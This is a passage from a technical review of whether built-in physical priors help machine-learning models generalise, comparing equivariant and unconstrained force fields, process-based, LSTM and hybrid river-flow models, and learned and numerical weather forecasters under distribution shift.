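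The same study also tested two substitutes for a constraint. The first adds a penalty to the loss when predictions for five randomly rotated copies of a molecule don't rotate with it. This left γ unchanged and multiplied the compute for each training step by six, so the error was almost 30% higher at a fixed compute budget. The second, augmentation, helped when data were repeated. On 1% of the data, repeated 100 times, the unconstrained network began to overfit and its error stopped following the power law. Augmentation restored the law with the original exponent of about 0.14. eSEN also kept its own exponent on the repeated data, so the gap between the two networks kept growing. In the collision study, by contrast, augmentation was enough to catch up with the equivariant network when data were scarce.

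Whether symmetry causes the steeper slopes is less clear, because the four networks differ in other ways. GemNet-OC has no equivariant vectors, yet its slope is steeper than EGNN's. It combines information from four atoms at a time, including the angle of twist about a bond, which may matter more than how it treats rotations. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also ran a more controlled comparison within eSEN, where raising the maximum order of the features from 2 to 4 made the slope steeper. But eSEN is rotationally equivariant at every order, and the higher orders let it represent finer angular detail, so this comparison shows the value of a more expressive equivariant network and doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry.

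The choice of unconstrained network matters too. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a basic message-passing network instead of an ordinary transformer because transformer training became unstable at larger sizes. They also limited every model to a size that fits in one GPU's memory. The most successful force fields without built-in rotational symmetry are transformers or contain them, and some are far larger than the models they tested.

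### Large force fields without rotational symmetry

Developers of several leading systems have dropped equivariance. The best known of these systems is AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. According to Brehmer and colleagues, the developers of AlphaFold 3 and of a system that generates molecular shapes found no benefit from equivariant architectures and chose ordinary ones with data augmentation. These choices are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison because AlphaFold 3 also differs from its predecessor in many other ways.

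Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*. They gave a nearly standard language-model transformer the raw coordinates of atoms, with no built-in rotational symmetry or rule about which atoms interact. A billion-parameter version trained on 4 million structures had energy and force errors competitive with those of a small eSEN model trained on the same data with the same number of operations. The eSEN model had only 6 million parameters, but it reuses each one many times per prediction. The transformer was faster to train and to run.

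The transformer learned much of what designers usually build in. When the researchers rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated with it almost exactly (average cosine similarity above 0.99). In the early layers, the attention weight between two atoms decreased roughly with the inverse square of their distance, as electrostatic forces do, and dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Designers of other force fields typically set a cutoff by hand in the same range. The researchers also fitted a scaling law to networks with 5, 30 and 90 million parameters, and it correctly predicted the performance of one with 306 million.

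A tie between two models at one budget doesn't show which would improve faster with a larger budget. But a tie would be unlikely if a network without symmetry constraints had a slope of 0.14 and eSEN had one of 0.40, unless the transformer had much lower error at small budgets. The simpler explanation is that much of the difference in slope came from the particular unconstrained network that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used. Comparing scaling laws for a modern transformer and eSEN on the same molecules would test this more directly, but nobody has published that comparison yet.

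On larger datasets, unconstrained models perform about as well as equivariant ones. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) scaled PET, a rotationally unconstrained network, to 730 million parameters and trained it on three large collections of inorganic materials. It matched the best equivariant models on a widely used materials-discovery benchmark. On a benchmark of small organic molecules, a smaller version of PET had lower energy errors than the equivariant model eSEN on all seven subsets and lower force errors on five.

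Equivariant networks have remained competitive. In *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained new versions of NequIP on the same three collections, about 113 million structures. Their largest model had an error of 0.129 on the benchmark's measure of thermal conductivity, compared with PET's 0.119, and both models' predicted crystal geometries deviated from the reference by 0.060 Å. The NequIP model has 32 million parameters, less than a twentieth as many as PET. They also made training 5 to 10 times faster with better software, so the computational disadvantage of equivariant networks was partly due to their software.

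At this scale, then, building in the symmetry no longer improves accuracy much, but it still seems to reduce the training needed. PET needed more passes through the data than published equivariant models, which Bigi and colleagues attribute to its having to learn the symmetry, although each pass took little enough compute to offset most of the difference. They also restored some of the symmetry after training by averaging PET's predictions over a grid of rotated copies of each input. The benchmark results include this averaging, though it had a significant effect only on the crystal geometries.

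### Which constraints a network can learn

Even the "unconstrained" networks have some symmetries built in. Bigi and colleagues explain why by roughly estimating how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need to train on to learn each symmetry. They assume that the energy changes appreciably when atoms move by about 0.1 Å. Mirror inversion takes 2 copies. Rotation takes about 20,000, the number of squares 0.1 Å wide needed to cover a sphere of radius 4 Å. Translation within a repeating cell 10 Å across takes about a million. Relabelling 30 neighbouring atoms takes 30 factorial, or about 3 × 10³².

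Models can learn rotational symmetry from a large dataset, which already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations. They can't learn in this way that relabelling atoms makes no difference, and nearly all modern force fields build that symmetry in. Kreiman and colleagues' transformer does too, since its final form ignores the order of the atoms. The dispute about symmetry in force fields is therefore mostly about rotations, and both sides keep a few very general priors, as computer vision did with convolution.

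The estimate probably exaggerates how hard relabelling is to learn. As an extreme test, Kreiman and colleagues gave their transformer information about the order of the atoms. After training, shuffling the atoms changed the predicted energy by less than 5% of the model's ordinary error. The model can have seen only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, so it must have generalised from those it saw.

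A network can violate energy conservation and still have low test error. The forces on atoms are the slope of an energy surface, so an isolated molecule can't gain energy by moving and then returning to its starting arrangement. A network can compute forces as the slope of its predicted energy, which guarantees this, or predict them directly, which is two to three times faster. Bigi and colleagues find that models with direct forces often do worse in simulations than conserving models, even when their test errors are equal or lower. They recommend direct forces mainly for pre-training. Kreiman and colleagues' transformer also drifted in energy during long simulations until they retrained it to compute forces from its predicted energy. Learning curves plot test error, so they would not show the value of this prior.

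Small violations of rotational symmetry can also change the result of a calculation. At high temperature, titanium atoms form a cubic arrangement that is unstable in calculations that leave out heat. An equivariant network predicts forces of exactly zero on this perfectly symmetric crystal, so a program searching for the lowest-energy arrangement leaves it unchanged. With PET, tiny asymmetries push the crystal into a different, more stable structure. This is arguably the better result for users who want a stable crystal, but the wrong one for those studying the cubic form. Users can restore the symmetry by removing the forces that break it.

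### Force fields on unfamiliar molecules

Most of the curves above measure error on structures much like those in training, so they provide little evidence about distribution shift. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields*, tested four large force fields on structures less like their training data. Two were versions of MACE, an equivariant network, one for organic molecules and one for materials. The others were EquiformerV2, an equivariant transformer, and JMP, which has 240 million parameters and trained on more than 100 million structures. They counted a structure as out-of-distribution if it was more than one standard deviation from the training average in the size of its forces, its number of atoms or the pattern of connections between neighbouring atoms.

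Force errors were 2 to 10 times larger on these structures, a striking increase given that about a third of a normally distributed training set lies more than one standard deviation from the mean. Part of the increase may occur because larger forces leave room for larger errors, but the organic version of MACE also did worse on molecules with unusually small forces. More surprisingly, the materials version's errors grew where forces were large and examples rare, even though the researchers tested it on its own training data.

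So equivariant networks can still have a large robustness gap. Equivariance doesn't constrain predictions for two atoms that are closer together than in any training example, just as quarter-turn symmetry didn't constrain predictions for faster pushes. The gap might be even larger without equivariance, but the main experiments don't compare equivariant with unconstrained networks.

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues tested their unconstrained transformer and eSEN on molecules whose chemical compositions were absent from training, and the two models had comparable errors. This suggests that an unconstrained network needn't have a higher OOD error, at least for new combinations of familiar elements. Without the corresponding errors on familiar compositions, we can't calculate a robustness gap for either model.

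A different kind of prior did help under shift. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan first trained a GemNet-T network to reproduce the forces from a fast approximate method, then froze most of it and trained the rest on accurate quantum-mechanical forces. They then ran the fast method on new molecules and adjusted the part they had frozen to fit its results, using no accurate forces for those molecules. The average force error on 10,000 new molecules fell from 22.9 to 19.9 thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström. The error on familiar molecules was 12.9, so the adjustment removed about 30% of the robustness gap.

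Despite that modest gain, the adjustment cut the data needed to recover from the shift by a factor of 10. The ordinary network needed half of the new dataset to bring its error on new molecules down to 12.9, but with the adjustment it needed only 5%. The low-compute method can be a simple physical approximation or even a small learned model, so it is a borderline structural prior, like simulated training data. It helps where equivariance doesn't because it supplies approximate answers for the unfamiliar molecules.

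### Diverse data instead of a prior

Another way to handle distribution shift is to train on data so varied that few conditions are unfamiliar. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web, lost much less accuracy than earlier models when tested on drawings and unusual photographs of familiar objects. Fang and colleagues (2022) varied the possible causes one at a time and found that this robustness came mainly from the diversity of the training images. The language in the captions and the size of the training set contributed little.

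Force fields have since provided a similar test. Most early datasets consisted of structures near equilibrium, where forces are small, and models trained on them systematically underestimate forces on distorted structures. According to *Six Open Questions*, the OMat24 dataset resolved this problem by adding structures heated or randomly shaken in simulation. The results of Kavanagh and colleagues show the effect with the architecture held fixed. On high-energy structures, the forces predicted by their large Allegro network, another equivariant design, averaged 92.8% of their true size after training on an older dataset and 96.9% after training on a collection that includes OMat24. NequIP's average rose only from 96.7% to 97.3%.

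That collection was also about 70 times larger, so size could explain some of the improvement. Other evidence suggests that variety matters more. *Six Open Questions* describes models trained on 400,000 carefully chosen structures that matched or beat models trained on OMat24, which is 250 times larger. The network must also be large enough. Even with the diverse data, Kavanagh and colleagues' smallest NequIP predicted forces at only 86% of their true size.

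The kind of variety also matters. When Kavanagh and colleagues expanded their training set from 10.5 million to 113 million structures, errors in thermal conductivity kept falling along a power law. That property depends on how a crystal responds when its atoms move, and most of the new structures had displaced atoms. Predictions of which new compounds are stable improved much less than expected from the trend. The remaining errors were concentrated in compounds of metals such as vanadium, chromium, manganese and iron, at 27 to 48 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, compared with 19.7 overall. Adding more structures with displaced atoms for compounds already in the training set does little to reduce these errors. Kavanagh and colleagues recommend more varied compositions and more consistent reference calculations for these metals, whose energies are hard to compute.

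These networks combine equivariance with diverse training data, which address different problems. Equivariance covers every orientation of a structure in the training set, while diverse data extend the range of structures. Diverse data are practical to obtain for molecules because a chemist can run a reference calculation on nearly any arrangement of atoms. A hydrologist can't produce a record flood on demand, but a network can learn from many river basins at once, some of which have had larger floods than others.

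## Tests on historical river-flow records

Hydrologists have daily flow records for hundreds of rivers, many of them going back to the 1960s, so they can train a network on many rivers at once and keep the recent decades for testing. Those decades are warmer than the earlier ones, which creates a natural distribution shift. River flow is also well suited to comparing process-based, data-driven and hybrid models. Hydrologists have used process-based models for decades, and the other two types are now well developed. All three predict flow from much the same inputs, daily weather and a description of the catchment (the area of land that drains to a river gauge).

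### Buckets and memory cells

HBV is a widely used process-based model, first developed for Scandinavian rivers. It treats a catchment as a few connected buckets for snow, soil moisture and groundwater. Rain and melting snow fill the buckets, evaporation and outflow empty them, and the equations conserve water. Snow melts in proportion to the number of degrees above a threshold temperature. Another equation sets the share of incoming water that passes through the soil towards the river:

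share = (soil moisture / soil capacity)^β

With β = 2, half-full soil passes on a quarter of the rain and full soil passes on all of it. HBV has about 14 such parameters, and hydrologists usually fit them separately to each river's flow record.

The usual data-driven model is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It processes the weather one day at a time and carries a list of numbers, its cell state, from each day to the next. Each number c changes by the rule

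c(today) = f · c(yesterday) + i · g

where f is the fraction kept, g is a candidate new value and i is the fraction of it to add. The network computes all three from the day's weather and its own previous output. Each number therefore works like a leaky bucket, and the network can carry the effect of a snowy winter into spring. But no number has to stand for snow or soil moisture, and nothing in the equations makes the water flowing out match the water coming in. Hydrologists usually train one LSTM on hundreds of catchments together, because it performs best that way.

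The hybrid keeps HBV's equations and uses an LSTM to set their parameters. The version described below runs 16 copies of HBV side by side and averages their outputs. The LSTM sets most parameters once for a whole period, but sets β and an evaporation factor every day. A daily β loosens the prior considerably. When the soil is half full, β = 1 passes on half of the rain and β = 4 passes on only a sixteenth. The network therefore has a lot of control over when water leaves, but less over the total, because any water held back stays in the buckets until it flows out or evaporates.

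The standard score for all these models is the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the observed flow from its mean)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the river's average flow every day scores 0. A score of 0.75 means the mean squared error is a quarter of the variance of the observed flow.

### Training on cool decades and testing on warm ones

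Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, compared the three kinds of model on 918 catchments in and around the Alps. They trained the models on data from 1960–1990 and tested them on data from 2000–2023, when the typical catchment was 1.4 °C warmer. They also tested separately on each catchment's five warmest years, which were 2.0 °C warmer. Precipitation changed little.

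They tested on rivers as well as years that were missing from the training data. They split the catchments into five groups, trained the networks on four and predicted the fifth, repeating this until every catchment had been treated as ungauged. For the LSTM and the hybrid, they averaged the predictions of five trained copies. HBV needs parameters, so for each test river they used those of the ten most similar catchments and averaged the ten simulations. As a reference, they also fitted HBV to each river's own record. The table gives the median NSE over all catchments.

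| Model | 1960–1990 | 2000–2023 | Five warmest years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Hybrid | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| HBV, borrowed parameters | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| HBV, fitted to each river | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The LSTM was the most accurate model in every period. This seems to contradict the paper's title because Bohl and colleagues define generalisation as the *change* in accuracy between climates. By that definition the hybrid did better in 2000–2023, because its median NSE stayed at 0.71 while the LSTM's fell by 0.04. The hybrid therefore had the smaller robustness gap, although the LSTM had the lower OOD error. HBV with borrowed parameters also had a small gap, but its squared error in the warm period was nearly twice the LSTM's.

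The two models scored closer together on the Kling-Gupta efficiency, which combines the correlation between predicted and observed flow with the ratios of their averages and variability. The LSTM fell from 0.76 to 0.71 and then to 0.69 in the warmest years, while the hybrid went from 0.72 to 0.70 to 0.69. The differences in the warm periods were not statistically significant. The LSTM still got the timing of high and low flows right in the warm period, but it predicted about 6% too little water and too little variation in flow. It kept its lead on NSE because that score depends mostly on timing.

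Someone planning a reservoir may not care about either score. In the open review of *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, Sacha Ruzzante pointed out that climate change studies usually report a percentage change from the past, and that the most accurate model isn't always the best at predicting that change. In his example, a river's peak flow rises from 100 units in the past to 150 in a warmer period. One model predicts 90 and then 135, which is too low both times but gives the correct rise of 50%. Another predicts 90 and then 148, which is more accurate in the warmer period but gives a rise of 64%.

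The published paper reports that mean flow fell by 4.6% between the cool and warm periods. HBV, the least accurate model from day to day, came closest with a predicted fall of 5.0%, compared with 7.6% for the hybrid and 8.5% for the LSTM. In the five warmest years the fall was 9.4%, and the hybrid came closest at 10.1%, compared with 7.4% for HBV and 12.6% for the LSTM. The LSTM also exaggerated the decline in high flows by 3 to 4 percentage points, but it best predicted the change in low flows in the warmest years.

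### How much of the loss comes from warming

The robustness gaps in this experiment are small, and a referee asked whether they could fall within the models' uncertainty. Bohl and colleagues used a sign test, which counts the catchments where one model lost more accuracy than another, and found that the LSTM's drop in accuracy differed significantly from those of the other two models. But neighbouring catchments share the same storms and warming, so 918 catchments provide far fewer than 918 independent tests.

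The 1960–1990 baseline is also a problem because it tested the networks on new rivers but in the same years they were trained on. A nearby river in the training set would have had the same storms, and a flexible network could learn peculiarities of those years, such as errors in the rainfall maps. Some of the LSTM's loss after 2000 may therefore come from the change of years rather than from temperature.

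Comparing the last two columns of the table avoids this problem, because none of the models trained on any year after 1990. From the full 2000–2023 period to its five warmest years, the LSTM's median NSE fell by 0.01 and the hybrid's by 0.03. This reverses the main result, though the LSTM's Kling-Gupta score still fell slightly more than the hybrid's. The evidence is weak because five years is a short record. The hybrid also had a small handicap in the warmest years, because Bohl and colleagues had its LSTM re-estimate the slow-changing parameters for the 2000–2023 test but not for the warmest-years test.

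The scoring rule may explain another part of the gaps. NSE divides the squared error by the variance of the flow in the period tested. High flows fell by 3.6% after 2000 and by 9.7% in the warmest years, which suggests that the variance shrank too. A model whose errors stayed the same size would then have a lower NSE. This affects all the models, so it doesn't change their ranking.

HBV also used less information than the other models. According to the appendix by Bohl and colleagues, the two networks received daily maximum and minimum temperatures and solar radiation. HBV's equations use only mean temperature, precipitation and potential evaporation (the amount that would evaporate if water were unlimited). The extra inputs may explain some of the LSTM's advantage.

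### Where snow makes a correct law misleading

In catchments where more than 30% of precipitation fell as snow, the hybrid lost its advantage in generalisation. The Kling-Gupta scores of all three models fell by similar amounts, and the LSTM was the most accurate in every period. The table gives the median NSE.

| Model | Snow, 1960–1990 | Snow, 2000–2023 | Rain, 1960–1990 | Rain, 2000–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
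| LSTM | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Hybrid | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| HBV, borrowed parameters | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

This is surprising at first, because HBV has an explicit equation for snow and the LSTM has none. To find the cause, Bohl and colleagues compared the snowpack inside HBV and the hybrid with gridded snow estimates for Austria and Switzerland. Both models held too little water as snow, by 22–24% in the cool period and by 33–37% in the warmest years. In the warm period the hybrid underestimated the mean flow of snowy rivers by 14% and HBV by 24%, compared with 7% for the LSTM. (The snow estimates also come from models, so these percentages are approximate.)

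One likely reason is that wind carries snowflakes past precipitation gauges, so the recorded precipitation is too low. An LSTM can learn to correct for this in snowy catchments, but a model that conserves water can't, because all the water in its river must come from the recorded precipitation. Conservation of water is a well-established law, but enforcing it on biased measurements makes the model misspecified. Engineers who fit HBV to one river often add a factor that scales up the snowfall. Bohl and colleagues left it out because the right value is hard to transfer to a river without a flow gauge.

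The melt equation may also be at fault, because it depends only on temperature, whereas real snow also melts in sunshine. Bohl and colleagues suggest testing more detailed snow equations but don't claim to have separated the two causes.

### Floods beyond the training record

An LSTM has an upper limit on the flow it can predict, which follows from its equations. The final layer multiplies each of the network's outputs (256 of them in Bohl and colleagues' version) by a weight and adds the results. Each output lies between −1 and 1, so the prediction can never exceed

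constant + sum of the absolute weights

however hard it rains. HBV has no such ceiling. Once its soil bucket is full, all further rain moves on towards the river, and twice as much rain produces roughly twice as much extra water. The hybrid inherits this behaviour. Whether the LSTM's ceiling matters in practice depends on how far it lies above the floods in the training data.

*Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) compared hybrids with LSTMs and process-based models on extreme floods. According to the preprint, the hybrids and the LSTMs performed similarly in most cases, but in the most extreme cases the hybrids had slightly lower errors and could produce higher peaks. The hybrids' advantage was therefore small and limited to the most extreme cases, where the structure of the equations should matter most.

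The results from the Alpine catchments fit this. On days when a river's flow was in its top 1%, all the models predicted too little water:

| Model | 1960–1990 | 2000–2023 | Five warmest years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −8% | −14% | −13% |
| Hybrid | −12% | −13% | −11% |
| HBV, borrowed parameters | −18% | −18% | −16% |

The LSTM was the best model for high flows in the familiar climate, but the hybrid was slightly better in the warmest years. This is one of the few measures on which the hybrid had both the smaller robustness gap and the lower OOD error. HBV uses the same equations as the hybrid, which put no upper limit on flow, but it still had the largest error in every period. Being able to produce a huge flood doesn't help a model much if its parameters are wrong for the river. Similarly, in earlier work that Bohl and colleagues cite, LSTMs predicted floods larger than any in their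 training data more accurately than several process-based models did.

### Rivers and regions without gauges

Most rivers in the world have no gauge, so hydrologists also test how well models transfer between places. Removing single rivers from the training set is a mild test, because their neighbours remain. Removing every gauge in a region is a much harder test, because that region's soils and weather may be unlike any in the remaining training data.

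Dapeng Feng and colleagues, who developed the hybrid that Bohl and colleagues used, ran both kinds of test in a 2023 study. According to Bohl and colleagues' summary, the hybrid roughly matched the LSTM on single missing rivers and outperformed it on whole missing regions, where it also predicted peak flows with less bias. The equations therefore seem to help more as the shift in location gets larger. A later global study by the same group found an exception in cold and polar climates, where the LSTM was slightly ahead, much as it was for snowy rivers in the Alps.

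A region missing from the training data is also a kind of data shortage, but Bohl and colleagues always trained on about 730 catchments. Calculating by what factor a prior reduces the data needed would require measuring performance with different numbers of catchments or lengths of record. In the cool period, HBV fitted to at least ten years of a river's own flow data scored 0.67, while the LSTM, trained only on hundreds of other rivers, scored 0.79.

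Training on many catchments can also make a warmer climate more familiar to a model. Air cools by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of altitude, so a catchment that warms by 1.4 °C becomes about as warm as one 200 metres lower. The Alpine training set runs from lowland valleys to high mountains, and for most catchments it includes a warmer one. Ruzzante made a similar point in the open review, noting that the LSTM generalised worst in the warmest catchments, which have no warmer neighbours in the training set. For the other catchments, the shift may be closer to interpolation than one would expect from the dates alone.

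If so, adding rivers from hotter countries should reduce the LSTM's robustness gap. The evidence that Bohl and colleagues cite is mixed. Wi and Steinschneider found that LSTMs trained on a wider area responded more realistically to artificial warming, but Reichert and colleagues found that adding catchments brought no such improvement. Both teams changed the temperatures fed to a trained model, so they had no observed flows to compare the response with and judged only whether it was plausible. Bohl and colleagues propose repeating the test with flow records from warm decades.

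### A process-based model that matches the LSTM

HBV is only one set of equations, and its low scores may reflect those equations more than process-based models in general. Hybrids can't settle this, because a network that sets the parameters may compensate for poor equations. A later section covers experiments that check this by deliberately damaging the equations. In *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, a preprint dated November, Xia (2026) took the more direct approach of trying to write better equations.

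Xia started from a simple bucket model called CaRT, with 11 parameters per catchment. Three principles limited how it could be extended. Water must be conserved, and it must flow from higher to lower potential. The third principle concerns averaging. If outflow grows with the fifth power of storage, a catchment where half the area stores 20% more water than average and the other half 20% less releases 41% more water than a uniform catchment with the same total. An equation that is right for one patch of soil is therefore wrong for the average of many patches. The error depends on how unevenly the water is spread, which depends on past weather, so the model needs extra variables to keep track of that history. An LSTM can learn to track it in training, but a bucket model does so only if someone adds the variables.

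Xia improved the model step by step with the help of two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each cycle began with a search for conditions in which the model was consistently wrong. For example, it predicted too much flow in the flat prairie basins of the United States. Field research suggested that this was because rain there first fills hollows in the ground and reaches the river only when they overflow. A store for this water was added to the model, and the agents trained the new version several times and compared it with the old one, catchment by catchment. A change was kept if it improved predictions overall, or if it improved them for some types of catchment without worsening the overall result. The agents cut the time between finding a fault and testing a remedy to hours. Xia guided the search throughout and often redirected the agents, so the discovery was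 not automated.

The final model, CaRT+, has 35 parameters per catchment. Like a hybrid, it uses a small neural network, which sets these parameters from fixed properties such as soil and altitude. But the network never receives weather data, so it can't adjust the equations from one day to the next, as the network in the hybrid HBV can.

Xia trained all the models on data from 1989–2008 and tested them on data from 2011–2019, giving each the same daily precipitation, temperature and potential evaporation. The table gives the median NSE for 602 British and 593 US catchments that also appeared in training. In the entity-aware LSTM, the catchment's fixed properties control how much new information enters the cell state.

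| Model | Britain, single | Britain, three averaged | US, single | US, three averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBV | 0.825 | 0.827 | 0.690 | 0.694 |
| Hybrid HBV | 0.832 | 0.837 | 0.713 | 0.719 |
| CaRT | 0.845 | 0.846 | 0.723 | 0.725 |
| CaRT+ | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.765 | 0.774 |
| LSTM | 0.869 | 0.879 | 0.751 | 0.781 |
| Entity-aware LSTM | 0.862 | 0.871 | 0.754 | 0.773 |

A single CaRT+ was about as accurate as a single LSTM and more accurate than the hybrid HBV. In this test, better equations therefore helped more than a network that adjusts HBV's equations daily. Even CaRT, with 11 parameters, was slightly more accurate than the hybrid. The most useful additions differed between the countries. Removing the changes to evaporation lowered CaRT+'s score by 0.015 in the US but only 0.001 in Britain, where changes to how quickly water leaves the hillslopes mattered most.

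The LSTMs moved ahead when Xia averaged three copies of each model, each trained from a different random start. Compared catchment by catchment, the averaged LSTMs led the averaged CaRT+ by 0.003 to 0.012. The entity-aware version led in the US too, by 0.008, although its median was slightly lower. Averaging helps most when the copies' predictions differ, and the CaRT+ predictions differed only about a quarter as much as those of the ordinary LSTMs. Both the equations and averaging reduce variance, but averaging requires more computation.

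These scores don't show whether Xia's equations suit rivers in general or only the British and US ones. A structural prior is supposed to be fixed before the model is given data, but Xia chose the equations of CaRT+ by checking many candidates against flow records from these two countries. With enough candidates, some additions will fit those rivers by luck. Xia guarded against this by choosing among candidates on years before 2011. Xia admits one exception, a snow store for Britain that was added after its results on the test years were known.

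Australia is a stronger check because its rivers weren't used to choose the equations. On 505 catchments there, most of them drier, a single CaRT+ reached a median NSE of 0.778, compared with 0.762 and 0.753 for the two LSTMs. The equations evidently aren't tailored to British and US rivers. But each model was trained afresh on Australian records, so this tests whether the *form* of the equations transfers and doesn't measure a trained model's OOD error. The test years also follow soon after the training years on all three continents, so the scores can't be compared with those for Alpine rivers after decades of warming.

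CaRT+ had mixed results on rivers without flow records. It matched the LSTMs on 64 British catchments left out of training. On 68 in the US, it scored 0.674, compared with 0.719 and 0.722 for the two LSTMs, and the averaged LSTMs scored higher still. Most of the shortfall came from dry basins. At Castle Creek in the Black Hills of South Dakota, much of the rain drains into porous rock and never reaches the gauge. Nobody had measured this loss, and it isn't reflected in the catchment properties supplied to the network, so a model that conserves water has to send the surplus down the river. CaRT+ predicted 2.7 times the observed volume, compared with 1.5 times for the LSTM. Conservation of water also caused errors in the Alps, where the gauges missed some of the snow.

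## Weather and climate models outside their training record

Weather and climate models have to predict the weather that river models take as input. They learn from a few decades of records, but people need them most for conditions missing from those records. The distribution shift may last a few days, as in a record-breaking heatwave, or be permanent, as in a warmer climate.

### Numerical models, learned forecasters and hybrids

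A numerical weather model is a process-based model that divides the atmosphere into grid cells and solves the equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture one time step at a time. Most clouds and all turbulence are smaller than a cell, so modellers approximate their average effect with simplified formulas called parameterisations. A finer grid would leave less to approximate, but halving the grid spacing takes roughly eight times the computation, according to Shipway and colleagues.

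A fully learned forecaster has no such equations. GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) each take the current state of the atmosphere, predict the state some hours later and use that prediction as the next input. All three trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. They match or beat ECMWF's own numerical model on many standard scores, using a thousandth of the computing time or less.

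The best-known hybrid is NeuralGCM, which Kochkov and colleagues published in 2024. Its physical solver handles the large-scale motion of the air, and a network handles the processes that the grid can't resolve:

rate of change = F_solver(whole atmosphere) + F_network(one column of air)

At each step, the solver calculates how winds carry heat and moisture around the globe. The network estimates the changes due to clouds, radiation and turbulence in each column of air. The model adds the two results, moves forward in time and passes the new state back to both parts. APHYNITY uses the same design to correct the pendulum equation.

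The solver and the network are also connected during training. Because the solver is differentiable, the training procedure can calculate how a small change in the network's weights would alter the forecast days later. The network therefore learns from how its errors affect the later forecast. In an older kind of hybrid, researchers train the network separately on stored examples and only then connect it to the solver.

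### Record-breaking weather

*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) compares ECMWF's numerical model with three learned forecasters, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on record heat, cold and wind. The numerical model had lower errors at nearly all forecast lengths. The learned forecasts were too cool for record heat and too warm for record cold, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the old record by a wider margin.

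Poor extrapolation would produce this pattern, but it may not be the only cause. A network trained to minimise squared error tends to smooth its forecast when the outcome is uncertain, which flattens ordinary extremes too. Whatever the cause, the ranking on everyday weather didn't hold for record-breaking events. The process-based model had the lower OOD error here, unlike HBV on the Alpine rivers, but a modern weather model has a much more complete set of equations than HBV, which consists of a few connected buckets.

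Sun and colleagues (2025) trained FourCastNet, a learned weather forecaster, on data without any Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, then tested it on Category 5 storms. It underestimated their strength. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network kept some skill there, presumably because it had learned from strong storms in other basins. Networks trained on many rivers benefit in a similar way. Training on other ocean basins doesn't help with a storm stronger than any basin has recorded.

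Neither study included a hybrid, so they can't show whether a physical solver would have helped a learned component in such weather. As a simpler safeguard, Shipway and colleagues suggest including both numerical and learned forecasts in the same ensemble.

### Learned forecasters in a warmer world

A warmer climate is a milder test of a ten-day forecast than it may seem. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) started AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecasts from every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049, using a detailed climate simulation for 2049. Compared with 2023, 1955 was about 1.4 °C cooler and 2049 about 1.5 °C warmer. The typical error in surface air temperature was similar in 2049 and 2023.

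This is partly because the starting state already contains the extra warmth, so the network only has to predict how the weather changes over the next few days. Rackow and colleagues infer that the dynamics behind those changes differ little between the climates. The 2049 test was also slightly easier for AIFS and GraphCast, because both had received extra training on output from ECMWF's numerical model, which produced the simulation.

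The average temperature was less reliable. The table gives the approximate drift in global mean temperature over ten days, compared with the reference data.

| Model | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | +0.3 °C | about 0 | −0.4 °C |
| GraphCast | +0.3 °C | about 0 | about 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.3 °C | −0.3 °C | −0.7 °C |

AIFS drifted towards its training climate, warming the cool year and cooling the warm one. Pangu-Weather cools in any climate, but it cooled more than twice as fast in 2049. GraphCast looks stable only because its cooling over land cancelled out its warming over the tropical oceans. Over land, all three models drifted most where 2049 differed most from 2023.

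A drift of 0.4 °C matters little in a ten-day forecast, but climate projections run for decades, and at that rate AIFS would lose the whole 1.5 °C of warming in less than six weeks. The drift is partly due to missing information, such as data on sea ice. All three models cooled the air over the Weddell Sea near Antarctica, where the simulation had lost ice that was present in their training years. Supplying sea ice as an input might reduce this error without adding any equations.

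### NeuralGCM above warmer oceans

NeuralGCM takes sea-surface temperature and sea ice as inputs, so researchers can warm the ocean and see how the simulated atmosphere responds. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) ran it for 36 simulated years with the ocean surface 2 °C or 4 °C warmer everywhere. The model had trained on data from 2001 to 2018, and in most regions sea temperatures rarely vary by more than 2 °C from year to year. There are no observations of such a warm world, so they compared the results with seven physics-based climate models. The table gives the global response per degree of ocean warming.

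| Model and ocean warming | Air temperature near the surface | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based models, +4 °C | +1.05 °C | +3.4% |
| NeuralGCM, +2 °C | +0.97 °C | +4.2% |
| NeuralGCM, +4 °C | +0.75 °C | +4.1% |

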